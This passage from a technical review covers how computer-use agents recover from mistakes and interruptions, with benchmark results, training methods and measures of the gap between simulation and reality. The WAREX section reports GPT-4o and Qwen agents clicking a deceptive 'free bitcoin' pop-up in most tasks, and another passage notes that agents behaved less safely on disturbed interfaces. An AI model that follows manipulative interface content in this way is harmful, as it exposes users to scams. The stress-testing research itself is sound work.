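These are averages of two runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The losses are plausible, however, because a failed attempt to go back can leave the agent in a worse state. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu after an attempted recovery, and the agent continued as if the menu were still open. EvoCUA completed far more tasks than Qwen3.5-9B despite being much worse at restoring earlier states, so an agent can do well on OSWorld without this skill.

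### Adding mistakes to the training data

The simplest way to teach recovery is to put a mistake into a good demonstration and add the steps that correct it. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ferret-UI Lite* for a 3-billion-parameter Apple agent designed to run on the user's device. In their example, they replace the agent's final action, declaring the task finished, with a pointless swipe, so that the agent appears to be stuck. They then generate the steps that correct this mistake.

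They also collected unscripted mistakes by running models on live interfaces. One model planned, another located the elements to click, and a third criticised the results. These runs included wrong actions and changes of plan that were absent from the human recordings. Another model filtered out poor or inconsistent runs.

Adding 17,000 synthetic trajectories raised the agent's average success on AndroidWorld over five runs from 19.6% to 25.2%, or six or seven more of the 116 tasks. The gain can't be credited to the injected mistakes, because the added data also included rewritten tasks and many ordinary attempts. Yang and colleagues report no results for an agent trained without the mistakes, or for a test that starts the agent from an error.

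An injected error is also easier to learn from than most real ones. In GUI-Reflection, a set of 8,640 phone trajectories with injected errors, each correction immediately follows the error. An agent trained on it can learn to react to a click that did nothing, but not to trace a wrong total back to a figure it copied 17 steps earlier.

RoTS and a system called ReRail instead start from errors that agents actually made. In RoTS, Bu and colleagues have an agent attempt each task four times, then expand the attempts into a tree. On successful branches, the system looks for fragile points where the agent could easily have gone wrong. It samples several possible actions at a state $i$, and a critic model estimates the share $r_i$ that are correct. The state's score is

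$$f_i=(1-r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{\text{parent}}+1)}{V_i+1}}$$

where $V_i$ and $V_{\text{parent}}$ count how often the system has already explored from this state and from the one before it, and $c$ sets the weight given to neglected states. The agent restarts from the highest-scoring state, which tends to produce new mistakes.

When a branch fails, one model compares the attempt with neighbouring ones, identifies the error and writes advice. A second model uses this advice to continue from the error. Like DAgger, this method labels states that agents reach by mistake, but the mistakes come from three existing agents instead of the one being trained. In practice, DAgger's teacher can fail to notice the error, and the advice helps with this.

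Bu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 800,000 steps from this process, a tenth of which included reflection on an earlier action. RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B. It was also more consistent, completing 33.8% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B. In a smaller experiment, success on OSWorld peaked at 21.4% when reflection made up a tenth of the data and fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection data, when it made up three-tenths. Even the final agents sometimes wasted steps by doubting correct actions.

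Hu and colleagues' ReRail applies a similar idea to longer tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model being trained, continues from an erroneous state with a hint about what went wrong, and gets more specific hints if it fails. If it still can't finish, a teacher model takes over. The training data includes only continuations that complete the task, with the hints removed, so the trained agent has to find the error itself.

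After training on 8,577 of these recoveries, the model detected 35.2% of errors in tasks it had not trained on, up from 19.9%. It also improved on tasks with no planted error. Given three attempts at each task, it completed 24.5% of MyPCBench at least once, compared with 9.2% before this training. On another benchmark, Odysseys, it completed 34.9%, up from 24.1%. Some of the MyPCBench gain may come from familiarity, because the training tasks were built from that benchmark.

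### Whether generated demonstrations are to blame

Agents of every kind struggled in these tests, including those trained on human recordings. OpenCUA-7B, which learned from people's actions, lost 53% of its success rate between depth 0 and depth 5 of GUI-RobustEval. RoTS-7B, which learned from generated data, lost 39%. They differ in more than their data, but Bu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several sets of 100,000 steps, using AgentNet for the human data:

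| Ordinary steps | Steps with reflection | Noticed the error | Success after an error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90,000 from repeated agent attempts | 10,000 from repeated agent attempts | 19.9% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 from RoTS | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 from RoTS | 10,000 from RoTS | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

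The second and third rows give the closest comparison of human and ordinary generated data, and agents trained on the two were about equally bad at recovering. Replacing a tenth of the human data with reflection data from RoTS helped much more than switching from human to ordinary generated data. For recovery, whether a person or a model produced the demonstrations therefore seems to matter less than whether they show how to get out of the mistakes agents make.

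People's mistakes may be a poor substitute for the agent's own in teaching recovery, because they are of a different kind. Hu and colleagues classify 84.3% of the original errors in AgentNet's human recordings as faults in execution, such as invalid clicks. Among their own agents' failures, 57.3% were faults in planning or perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year. The mistakes in the human recordings therefore mostly involve problems that agents already handle fairly well.

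This comparison probably favours RoTS somewhat, because two of the three agents whose mistakes went into its training data belong to families that also supplied mistakes for the test, although the tasks were different. The set from repeated attempts also kept correct steps from failed runs, so it doesn't represent a pipeline that accepts only efficient successes. An agent trained only on efficient successes could be worse at recovering than the results for either the human or the ordinary generated data suggest. Hu and colleagues list several training sets with only flawless trajectories, including AgentTrek's replayed tutorials, but neither they nor Bu and colleagues report training the same model with and without that kind of filtering.

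## Interruptions and faults that come from the interface

An agent can also reach an atypical state without making a mistake, such as when a permission prompt appears, a page fails to load or someone else buys the last seat. As with its own errors, it has to notice that the screen isn't the one it expected. After a misclick it should usually go back, but after an interruption it may need to dismiss something, wait, ask the user or give up.

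### What an agent should do about each disturbance

| Disturbance | Example while booking a flight | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or update dialog | The airline's app asks for the phone's location | Refuse or postpone it unless the task requires it |
| Advertisement or cookie banner | A hotel offer covers the search form | Close it without accepting the offer |
| Login wall or CAPTCHA | The site wants a password, or proof that the visitor is human | Hand over to the user, unless the user has authorised a saved login |
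| Slow page | The fares are still loading | Wait |
| Failed page | The browser shows a server error | Reload, and report the problem if it persists |
| Changed layout | The date picker has moved | Find the control by its label or function |
| Hidden control | The baggage options are further down the page | Scroll, or open the relevant menu |
| Impossible task | Every acceptable flight to Denver is full | Stop, explain, and ask before changing the task |

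*StressWeb* (2026), a test of web agents, sorts disturbances into those that affect what the agent perceives, how it selects an action, and whether the site carries the action out. For example, a banner covering the search form affects perception, a misleading label affects selection, and a click that does nothing is a failure of execution.

Reloading isn't always safe. If the page fails just after the agent clicks "Pay", the agent should look for a confirmation before trying again, because a second click could buy a second ticket.

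How long to keep reloading depends on whether the fault is temporary. Suppose a share $q$ of failed pages have a temporary fault, and each reload clears such a fault with probability $c$. After $k$ reloads that didn't help, the probability that the fault is temporary is

$$\frac{q(1-c)^k}{q(1-c)^k+(1-q)}$$

With $q=0.9$ and $c=0.7$ (invented numbers), the probability that the fault is temporary falls from 90% to 73% after one failed reload, 45% after two and 20% after three. An agent should therefore not give up at the first error page, but after three or four failed reloads it should tell the user.

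### GUI-Robust's fixed recordings

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,318 tasks, collected by recording volunteers as they used 392 websites and desktop programs. In 200 of them, something went wrong: a click had no effect, a page was slow, the connection dropped, or a login page, CAPTCHA, advertisement or cookie dialog appeared. Besides clicking and typing, an agent can wait or call a person, and the test counts these actions as correct when the situation requires them.

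At each step, the model receives the task, the recorded screenshot and its own earlier predictions. It then predicts the next action and where to perform it. A task counts as a success only if every step matches the recording.

| Model | Type | Success, ordinary tasks | Success, anomalies | Correct actions, ordinary tasks | Correct actions, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 21.6% | 4.7% | 35.4% | 28.9% |
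| CogAgent-9B | Specialised | 14.4% | 2.1% | 33.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.3% | 0% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 1.3% | 0% | 57.0% | 48.5% |

The general models were better than the specialised models at choosing what to do, but they almost never located the right element on the screen. The specialised models could usually find elements but often chose the wrong action. For example, when a login page appeared on the Chinese site 58.com, UI-TARS chose to click the link to 58.com, which would have led back to the login page.

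The ordinary and anomalous tasks are different tasks, so some of the drop may be due to a difference in difficulty. Yang and colleagues suggest the specialised models are rigid outside their training distribution, but they didn't compare models trained on different data.

### D-GARA's live interruptions

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents while they operate real Android apps. It has 152 tasks in eight apps, including Amazon, Weibo and Google Maps. A program reads the text on each screen and triggers an interruption when certain words appear. In a map app, for instance, it can show a request for the phone's location. If the agent accepts, the phone opens its settings, and if the agent refuses, the app closes.

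About 43% of the interruptions concern the network and 28% the battery or overheating. The rest are update prompts, feedback forms, crashes and permission requests. After each action, another program checks whether the app has reached the goal, so detours don't count against the agent.

Let $B$ be the set of tasks an agent completes without interruptions and $I$ the set it completes with them. The robust success rate is

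$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{|B\cap I|}{|B|}$$

| Model | Type | Without interruptions | With interruptions | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | Specialised | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | Specialised | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The RSR exaggerates the harm from interruptions. UI-TARS completed 77 tasks without interruptions and 60 with them, but only 37 in both conditions. So it completed 23 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. Results evidently vary a lot between attempts, and UI-TARS would probably have failed some of the 40 tasks it completed only without interruptions if it had attempted them a second time under the same conditions.

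Agents usually dealt with a dialog by pressing "Close". Chen and colleagues also tried dialogs that offered only the more demanding option, such as "Install Now". On these, the RSR was 41.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.3% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, compared with 96.2% and 82.4% on dialogs with both buttons. Learning to close dialogs is useful, but it doesn't teach an agent to install an update and then return to the task.

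Interruptions can also affect an agent's later actions. In one case, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term, and the crash cleared the search box. GPT-4o reopened the app and returned to the search page, but its action history still included the typing, and it pressed the search button without entering the term again.

### Why recordings and live tests can disagree

GPT-4o completed no anomalous tasks in GUI-Robust and 60.5% of the interrupted tasks in D-GARA. Much of this difference arises because D-GARA gave the agents the coordinates of the elements on the screen, whereas GUI-Robust made them find the elements in a screenshot. Without the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success in D-GARA fell to 45.3% on undisturbed tasks and 41.3% on interrupted ones. The drop caused by interruptions also shrank, from 12 percentage points to 4, because the agent was already failing many tasks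 without them.

Testing against fixed recordings also penalises an agent for taking a different route that works. If the volunteer in the recording closed an update dialog, an agent that presses "Install Now" fails the task. In a live test, the agent can install the update and then book the flight.

But recordings can be too lenient as well, because a wrong choice never changes the next screenshot. An agent that chooses to install the update still gets the booking form next, so its score at that step doesn't depend on whether it could have returned to the form. Recordings are therefore better for measuring whether an agent recognises a disturbance, and live tests for measuring whether it can still finish the task.

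Recordings have the advantage that they can include real CAPTCHAs and login pages from sites that would block an automated test. Live tests mostly use dialogs that researchers wrote.

### AnTrap: disturbing both the phone and the agent

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, a test with 236 Android tasks and ten kinds of disturbance. In some, the phone shows a pop-up, blurs part of the screen, stops responding, jumps to the home screen or keeps going back a page. Others imitate the agent's own errors, for example by showing the model a screenshot from three steps earlier, changing a button's label from "Save" to "Delete" for one step, or moving a click by 20 to 50 pixels.

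Each attempt includes one disturbance, and a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column averages all the kinds of disturbance that apply:

| Model | Undisturbed | Pop-up | Frozen phone | Jump to another screen | Average, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
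| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5% | 60.2% | 55.5% | 54.2% | 62.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 26.3% | 47.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 28.0% | 23.7% | 13.6% | 21.8% |

People's success hardly changed, so the disturbances didn't make the tasks much harder for someone who could recognise them. Every model did worse. The GUI-Owl and UI-TARS models, which specialise in operating interfaces, weren't consistently more fragile than the general models. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B lost 7.1 points on average, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the older GUI-Owl-7B lost 15.4.

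The frozen phone may be harder to handle than it looks, because a freeze can use up to a quarter of the original step limit and Gan and colleagues raise the limit by only 15%. Some agents that sensibly waited may then have run out of steps.

Allowing three attempts also hides some of the harm, because a user who asks for one booking gets only one attempt. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A disturbance that halves $p$ from 50% to 25% therefore lowers the three-attempt score only from 88% to 58%.

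### WAREX: failed pages and deceptive offers

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) routes traffic between the agent's browser and the website through a program that can delay a page, replace it with an error or add a pop-up. This works with existing tests, without changes to the agent or the site. Kara et al. used it on WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, a set of replicas of popular sites. They ran a different agent on each test, all using GPT-4o.

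They also tried adding a short instruction to reload the page after a temporary error:

| Test | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, a network error cut the average attempt from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent declared the task impossible instead of reloading. On WebVoyager, the instruction restored almost all of the lost success, so the agent there could recover but didn't by default. On REAL, the instruction made the agent persist for 19 steps instead of 6 after a network error, but the agent didn't complete more tasks.

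Delaying a site's scripts had less effect on WebVoyager's live sites than on the replicas. Kara and colleagues explain that a live page loads so many scripts that delaying a few does little, whereas each script matters more on a simple replica. A fault can therefore do more harm in a simulation than on the real web.

The agents usually closed harmless pop-ups, but they usually did not close a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and had a large "Accept" button. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of REAL's 112 tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. The button opened an unrelated website, where some agents tried to continue the original task.

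### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of visual, timing, behavioural and misleading disturbances. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. The disturbances caused relative reductions in their success rates of between 13.8% and 78.6%. An agent that normally completed half its tasks would complete 43% of all tasks after the smallest reduction and 11% after the largest.

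Most of the agents shared a model, so the software around it probably explains much of this variation, although the phone agents also had different tasks. Each attempt was limited to ten steps, which left few for dealing with interruptions. Wu and colleagues also found that the agents behaved less safely on disturbed interfaces.

Larger models aren't reliably more robust. In *AndroidReality* (2026), which tests phone agents, every agent lost between 13 and 36 points. With unexpected transitions between screens, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost only 2.3 points, but the smaller 2B version lost 29.5 and the much larger GUI-Owl-32B lost 26.1. Some agents dismissed pop-ups and notifications and lost few steps. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how well the best current agents handle these problems.

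### Moved and hidden controls

Unlike a pop-up, a redesigned page or a user's large-text setting is a lasting change. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness tests mostly use temporary or artificial changes and neglect lasting, personalised ones. Even a change of screen resolution can cause trouble. It is among the conditions in *AgentHijack* (2026), a desktop test, that expose weaknesses in UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

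Off-screen controls are a more ordinary problem. *Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu et al., October 2026) tested seven models on reaching a particular element in an Android app. In 26 cases the element was visible and the model only had to click it, while in 192 cases the model had to swipe first. The models chose correctly 90.1% of the time when they had to click and 42.9% when they had to swipe. In 83.7% of the failed swipe cases, they clicked the wrong visible element.

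The models got 25.3% of horizontal swipes right, compared with 57.4% of vertical ones. The specialised models GUI-Owl, UI-Venus 1.5 and MAI-UI got every click right but at most about 42% of the swipes. General models also did better on clicks than on swipes. Surprisingly, the models did worse when the target was partly visible than when it was completely hidden. The scoring may be too strict for partly visible buttons, because tapping one can work on a real phone.

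In a second set of cases, GPT-6-Luna, a newer general model, recognised the need to swipe 58.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model, Hagasu, to draw numbered boxes around the parts of the screen that scroll. The boxes raised GPT-6-Luna's rate to 65.7%. Across three agents, they raised success on 18 complete tasks from 64.8% to 82.7%, but added about 49 seconds to each attempt.

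Boxes drawn by people didn't help the models recognise the need to swipe any more than Hagasu's boxes did, so the remaining difficulty seems to be deciding to look further rather than knowing which areas scroll. Demonstrations might add to this difficulty if the teacher already knows where everything is or works from a text description of the whole page, but the study didn't test that.

### Tasks that have become impossible

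Agents can also search for too long. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the videos by date and scrolled endlessly, although YouTube was only founded in 2005. An agent needs to scroll far enough to find the baggage options, but stop if the site has none.

Most of the live tests don't measure whether an agent gives up when it should, because the researchers kept every task possible. AnTrap doesn't penalize an agent that never gives up, and training an agent on it would reward persistence. GUI-Robust counts calling a person as correct, but its fixed recordings can't measure how long an agent would try first.

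*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make matched pairs of possible and impossible tasks for agents that call functions. The method collects several successful attempts at a task, finds the functions that all of them used, and removes those functions. The same idea could work on a replica site, for example by removing the only button that submits a booking. Testing an agent on both versions would show whether it gives up too easily or never gives up. However, the altered task may still be possible by a route that none of the successful attempts took.

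### Training with interruptions

Developers could add disturbances to the replica sites on which agents train. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) already generates websites with pop-up advertisements, cookie dialogs and network delays, but for testing agents. One AI agent plans a task and a second builds the site. A third checks the site against a list of rules and adds the disturbances. A fourth carries out the planned solution in a real browser, and the system rejects the task if the solution fails. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed.

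Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.9%. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the models on the same sites without the disturbances, so these scores don't show how much the disturbances lowered performance. Like Weblica's generated sites, the test sites have no server. Using WebForge to produce training data is only a proposal so far.

Gan and colleagues did train agents with disturbances, using reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. They trained separate copies of two specialised models, each on a single kind of disturbance, plus one copy on a mixture of all ten:

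| Model and disturbance in the test | Before training | Trained without disturbances | Trained on this disturbance | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B, pop-ups | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, pop-ups | 28.0% | 29.2% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, frozen phone | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, frozen phone | 23.7% | 24.6% | 26.3% | 25.0% |

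Training with pop-ups helped the agents handle them, but training with a frozen phone barely helped them cope with freezes. Gan and colleagues conclude that training on disturbances isn't enough to overcome problems that last several steps. This is a strong conclusion to draw from two 7-billion-parameter models and 600 training tasks. The mixture of disturbances may have done worse because each kind got only about a tenth of the practice. The researchers also didn't test the models trained on pop-ups with any other disturbance, so we can't tell whether that training helps with other kinds.

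*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, and with generated demonstrations. UI-TARS-1.5-7B proposes several actions at a time, and the system tries the most common ones in separate virtual machines, keeping only the attempts that pass OSWorld's own checks. The model then trains on those attempts, with more weight on tasks it rarely solved.

For one version of the training data, the researchers interrupted some of the attempts with notifications, dialogs, or a simulated second person working in another window. They wrote 153 such interruptions, used 129 for training and kept 24 for the test. They also trained versions with online reinforcement learning. The scores below are the share of 300 OSWorld tasks completed in at least one of eight attempts:

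| Training | Undisturbed tasks | Tasks with new interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original UI-TARS | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, undisturbed | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, interrupted | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| Generated demonstrations, undisturbed | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| Generated demonstrations, some interrupted | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Training on generated demonstrations without interruptions raised success on interrupted tasks by 8 points, so these demonstrations didn't make this agent more fragile overall. Adding interruptions to the training data raised success by only another 0.7 points, or two tasks. Most of the improvement came from learning the tasks themselves, and 86 of the 300 test tasks had been available for training. On the other 214, the agent trained with interruptions completed 5.1%, compared with 1.9% for the original model.

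The test may be too easy to pass to show a benefit. When one success in eight attempts is enough, an interruption that halves the chance of success on each attempt from 50% to 25% lowers the score only from 99.6% to 90%. The 24 test interruptions also came from the same collection as the training ones, so they were new examples but not necessarily new kinds of interruption. Dismissing an unfamiliar notification is some evidence that the training carries over, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it helps an agent faced with a login wall or a frozen app.

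## How the gap between training environments and real use is measured

A developer who tests an agent only on replica sites needs to know how far to trust the result. Developers can check whether synthetic sessions look like real ones, or compare success rates in simulation and reality. A stricter method is to count how often an agent passes a task in simulation but fails the same task in reality. Researchers developed most of these measures for robots, image generators or agents that call functions, so the measures need some adapting for agents that use a screen.

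### Comparing real and synthetic data

A simple test is to train a classifier to tell real sessions from synthetic ones. Let $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a session $\tau$ in real and synthetic data. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

$$A^*=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_\tau|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|$$

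TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. An accuracy of 75% means the distance is at least 0.5. It could be larger, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

On the web, such classifiers are often almost perfect. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), the best one correctly sorted all 600 test visits into people, simple bots and AI agents, even though it hadn't trained on the tasks involved. But only 24 of the visits were human, and a classifier that mislabels one person in ten would still label all 24 correctly about 8% of the time.

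High classifier accuracy doesn't show that the difference between agent and human data matters, or even that the agent causes it. The human data in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) are mouse movements from people solving CAPTCHAs, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise CAPTCHA solving. A useful control is to test whether a classifier can also separate two collections of real data, as the AutoGUIWorld researchers did with screenshots. If it separates them as easily as it separates synthetic from real data, high accuracy on synthetic data is less worrying.

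Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts or images so that similar ones are close together. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, adapted several of them to agents that call functions. One is the Fréchet distance, which researchers also use to compare simulated and real camera images in robotics. It summarises the real embeddings by their mean $\mu_R$ and covariance $\Sigma_R$, does the same for the synthetic ones, and calculates

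$$d^2=\lVert\mu_R-\mu_S\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_S-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_S)^{1/2}\right)$$

When each session is described by a single number, the squared distance simplifies to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose real sessions average 20 steps with a standard deviation of 10, and synthetic ones average 12 with a standard deviation of 4. Then $d^2=8^2+6^2=100$ and the distance is 10. A developer can't tell from this distance whether the synthetic data contain unrealistic sessions or lack some kinds of real ones.

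Nearest-neighbour precision and recall separate these two problems. Let $d_k(r)$ be the distance from a real session $r$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the real sessions. Precision is the share of synthetic sessions $s$ that are at least this close to some real one:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf 1\bigl[\,\lVert s-r\rVert<d_k(r)\ \text{for some } r\in R\,\bigr]$$

Recall, conversely, is the share of real sessions that are close to a synthetic one. If 1% of real sessions contain an expired login and the synthetic data contain none, precision can be 100% and recall 99%, even though the agent will have had no practice with expired logins.

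SynAE also uses total variation distance to compare the functions that agents call. The same measure is easy to apply to clicks and keystrokes. Clicks make up about 63% of the actions in AgentNet's human recordings and 41% of those in NVIDIA's generated ProCUA data. If all other actions are grouped into one category, the distance between the two datasets is 0.22.

SynAE also measures whether the same functions tend to follow one another in real and generated data. Applied to computer use, this could show whether people press "back" after opening a wrong page more often than a teacher model does, which overall counts of actions would not show. But the measure weights each situation by its frequency in the real data, so rare situations hardly affect the score.

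Wang and colleagues designed SynAE to check synthetic test data. In experiments that used existing benchmarks in place of real data, they damaged datasets in controlled ways and found that no single measure caught every fault. For example, a dataset made of copies of one real session has perfect precision but almost no variety. They didn't examine whether training on higher-scoring data produces better agents. MAP's comparisons of people's and agents' recordings have the same limitation.

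All these measures compare finished sessions. To compare the environments themselves, roboticists replay a real robot's actions in the simulator and measure how far the simulated states drift from the recorded ones. Aljalbout and colleagues give the offline replay error as

$$\mathcal E=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\rVert^2$$

Two web pages have no natural distance between them, as two positions of a robot arm do. A developer could instead replay a person's recorded clicks on a replica of the website and note the first step at which an expected button or message is missing. This would take little work, but it would test only the sequences of clicks that people had recorded.

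### Comparing success rates

The simplest measure of outcomes is the performance gap, $|S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{real}}|$, where each $S$ is a success rate. Developers often care more about whether a simulator identifies the better of two agents. For $N$ agents with simulated scores $x_i$ and real scores $y_i$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

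It equals 1 when the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the agents' ranks, so it measures only whether the order is right. Mean maximum rank violation takes account of how much a wrong order matters:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_j\;|y_i-y_j|\;\mathbf 1\bigl[(x_i<x_j)\ne(y_i<y_j)\bigr]$$

Ranking two agents in the wrong order adds little to MMRV if their real success rates are 50% and 52%, but a lot if they are 30% and 60%. MMRV comes from robotics, but it needs only two scores per agent, so it works unchanged for web agents.

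Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, provide a rare set of figures for the web. They wrote 532 tedious tasks for WebArena's mock sites, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts, and another 70 for real websites. They tested three general models with undisclosed training data, all running in the same agent software:

| Model | Simulated tasks | Real tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
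| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |

The models rank in the same order on both sets, so the Spearman correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. The Pearson correlation is 0.9998, but GPT-5 scores 16.9 points lower on the real tasks. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.57, so an improvement of 10 points in simulation corresponds to only about 6 on the real sites. Neither correlation reflects these differences, because neither depends on how steep or how high the line is.

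With only three models, a random order would match one time in six. GPT-5 also leads Gemini by only five tasks on the real sites, 22 to 17.

Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5's drop, since a 95% confidence interval for its score on the real tasks runs from about 22% to 43%. But the real tasks are different and may be harder. Miyai and colleagues report that many real sites blocked the agents and that changing content made answers difficult to check. People scored 50.2% on the simulated tasks, and a human score on the real tasks would have helped to show whether they were harder.

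The same pattern appears in robotics. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a video-based simulator whose scores had a correlation of 0.86 with a robot policy's real performance across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions. However, the simulator underestimated how often the policy succeeded.

Another robot study measured whether simulators make policies fail for the same reasons as reality does. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot-control models on tabletop tasks while changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. If $S_d$ is a model's success rate under disturbance $d$, its sensitivity to that disturbance is

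$$I_d=\frac{\max_{d'}S_{d'}-S_d}{\max_{d'}S_{d'}-\min_{d'}S_{d'}}$$

This is 0 for the least harmful disturbance and 1 for the most harmful. The averages over the five models were:

| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM simulator | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena simulator | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

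A developer relying on VLA-Arena would work on layouts even though new objects were the bigger problem. REALM also ranked the models more accurately, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.575 for VLA-Arena. The real-world figures come from only five attempts for each combination of model, task and disturbance.

This measure would be particularly useful for pop-ups, slow pages and server errors. A developer who used only WAREX's replicas, for example, would have overestimated the harm from delayed scripts.

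Training a model in a simulator can affect how well the simulator predicts the model's real results. A little fine-tuning in REALM raised the average Spearman correlation to 0.875. But with 20 demonstrations per task, REALM's sensitivities matched the real robot's less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the models had overfitted. Tests on a replica site may likewise be poor predictors of real results for an agent trained heavily on that site.

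A few real trials can also be used to correct an estimate from many simulated ones. The survey describes SureSim, a robotics method that does this and calculates a confidence interval for real performance. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 1,000 tasks on replicas, and a developer also runs 50 of those tasks on the live sites. If five of the 50 pass only on the replica and none pass only on the live site, the estimated live success rate is 80 − 10 = 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 50 live runs alone would give a margin of about 13 points. SureSim's researchers found no benefit when the correlation between simulated and real outcomes was low.

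### Passes that turn into failures

If an agent has the same success rate on a replica and a live site, it may still succeed at different tasks on each. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, therefore compare results case by case. Their False Clearance Risk is the probability that something fails in reality given that it passed in simulation:

$$\mathrm{FCR}=P(\text{real result}=\text{fail}\mid\text{simulated result}=\text{pass})$$

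Researchers tested this in a smart home by running 240 trials of switching lights on or off, first in a simulator and then on real lights. The trials used fixed commands, so they tested the simulator rather than an agent. The simulator passed every trial. With the real lights, a camera showed the wrong state shortly after the command in 42 trials (17.5%), and the home's software reported the wrong state in 20. There were no failures once the lights had settled.

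The result therefore depends on how the researchers define success and when they check for it. For a flight booking, a confirmation page might appear before the airline issues the ticket, so a check right after the click and one an hour later could give different results. Zhan and colleagues also exclude trials without reliable evidence and report how many there were, instead of assuming that simulation and reality agreed in those trials. Web tests could do the same when a judge can't read a page.

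Even without case-by-case records, the two success rates set a minimum. At most $S_{\text{real}}$ of all attempts can pass in both settings, so

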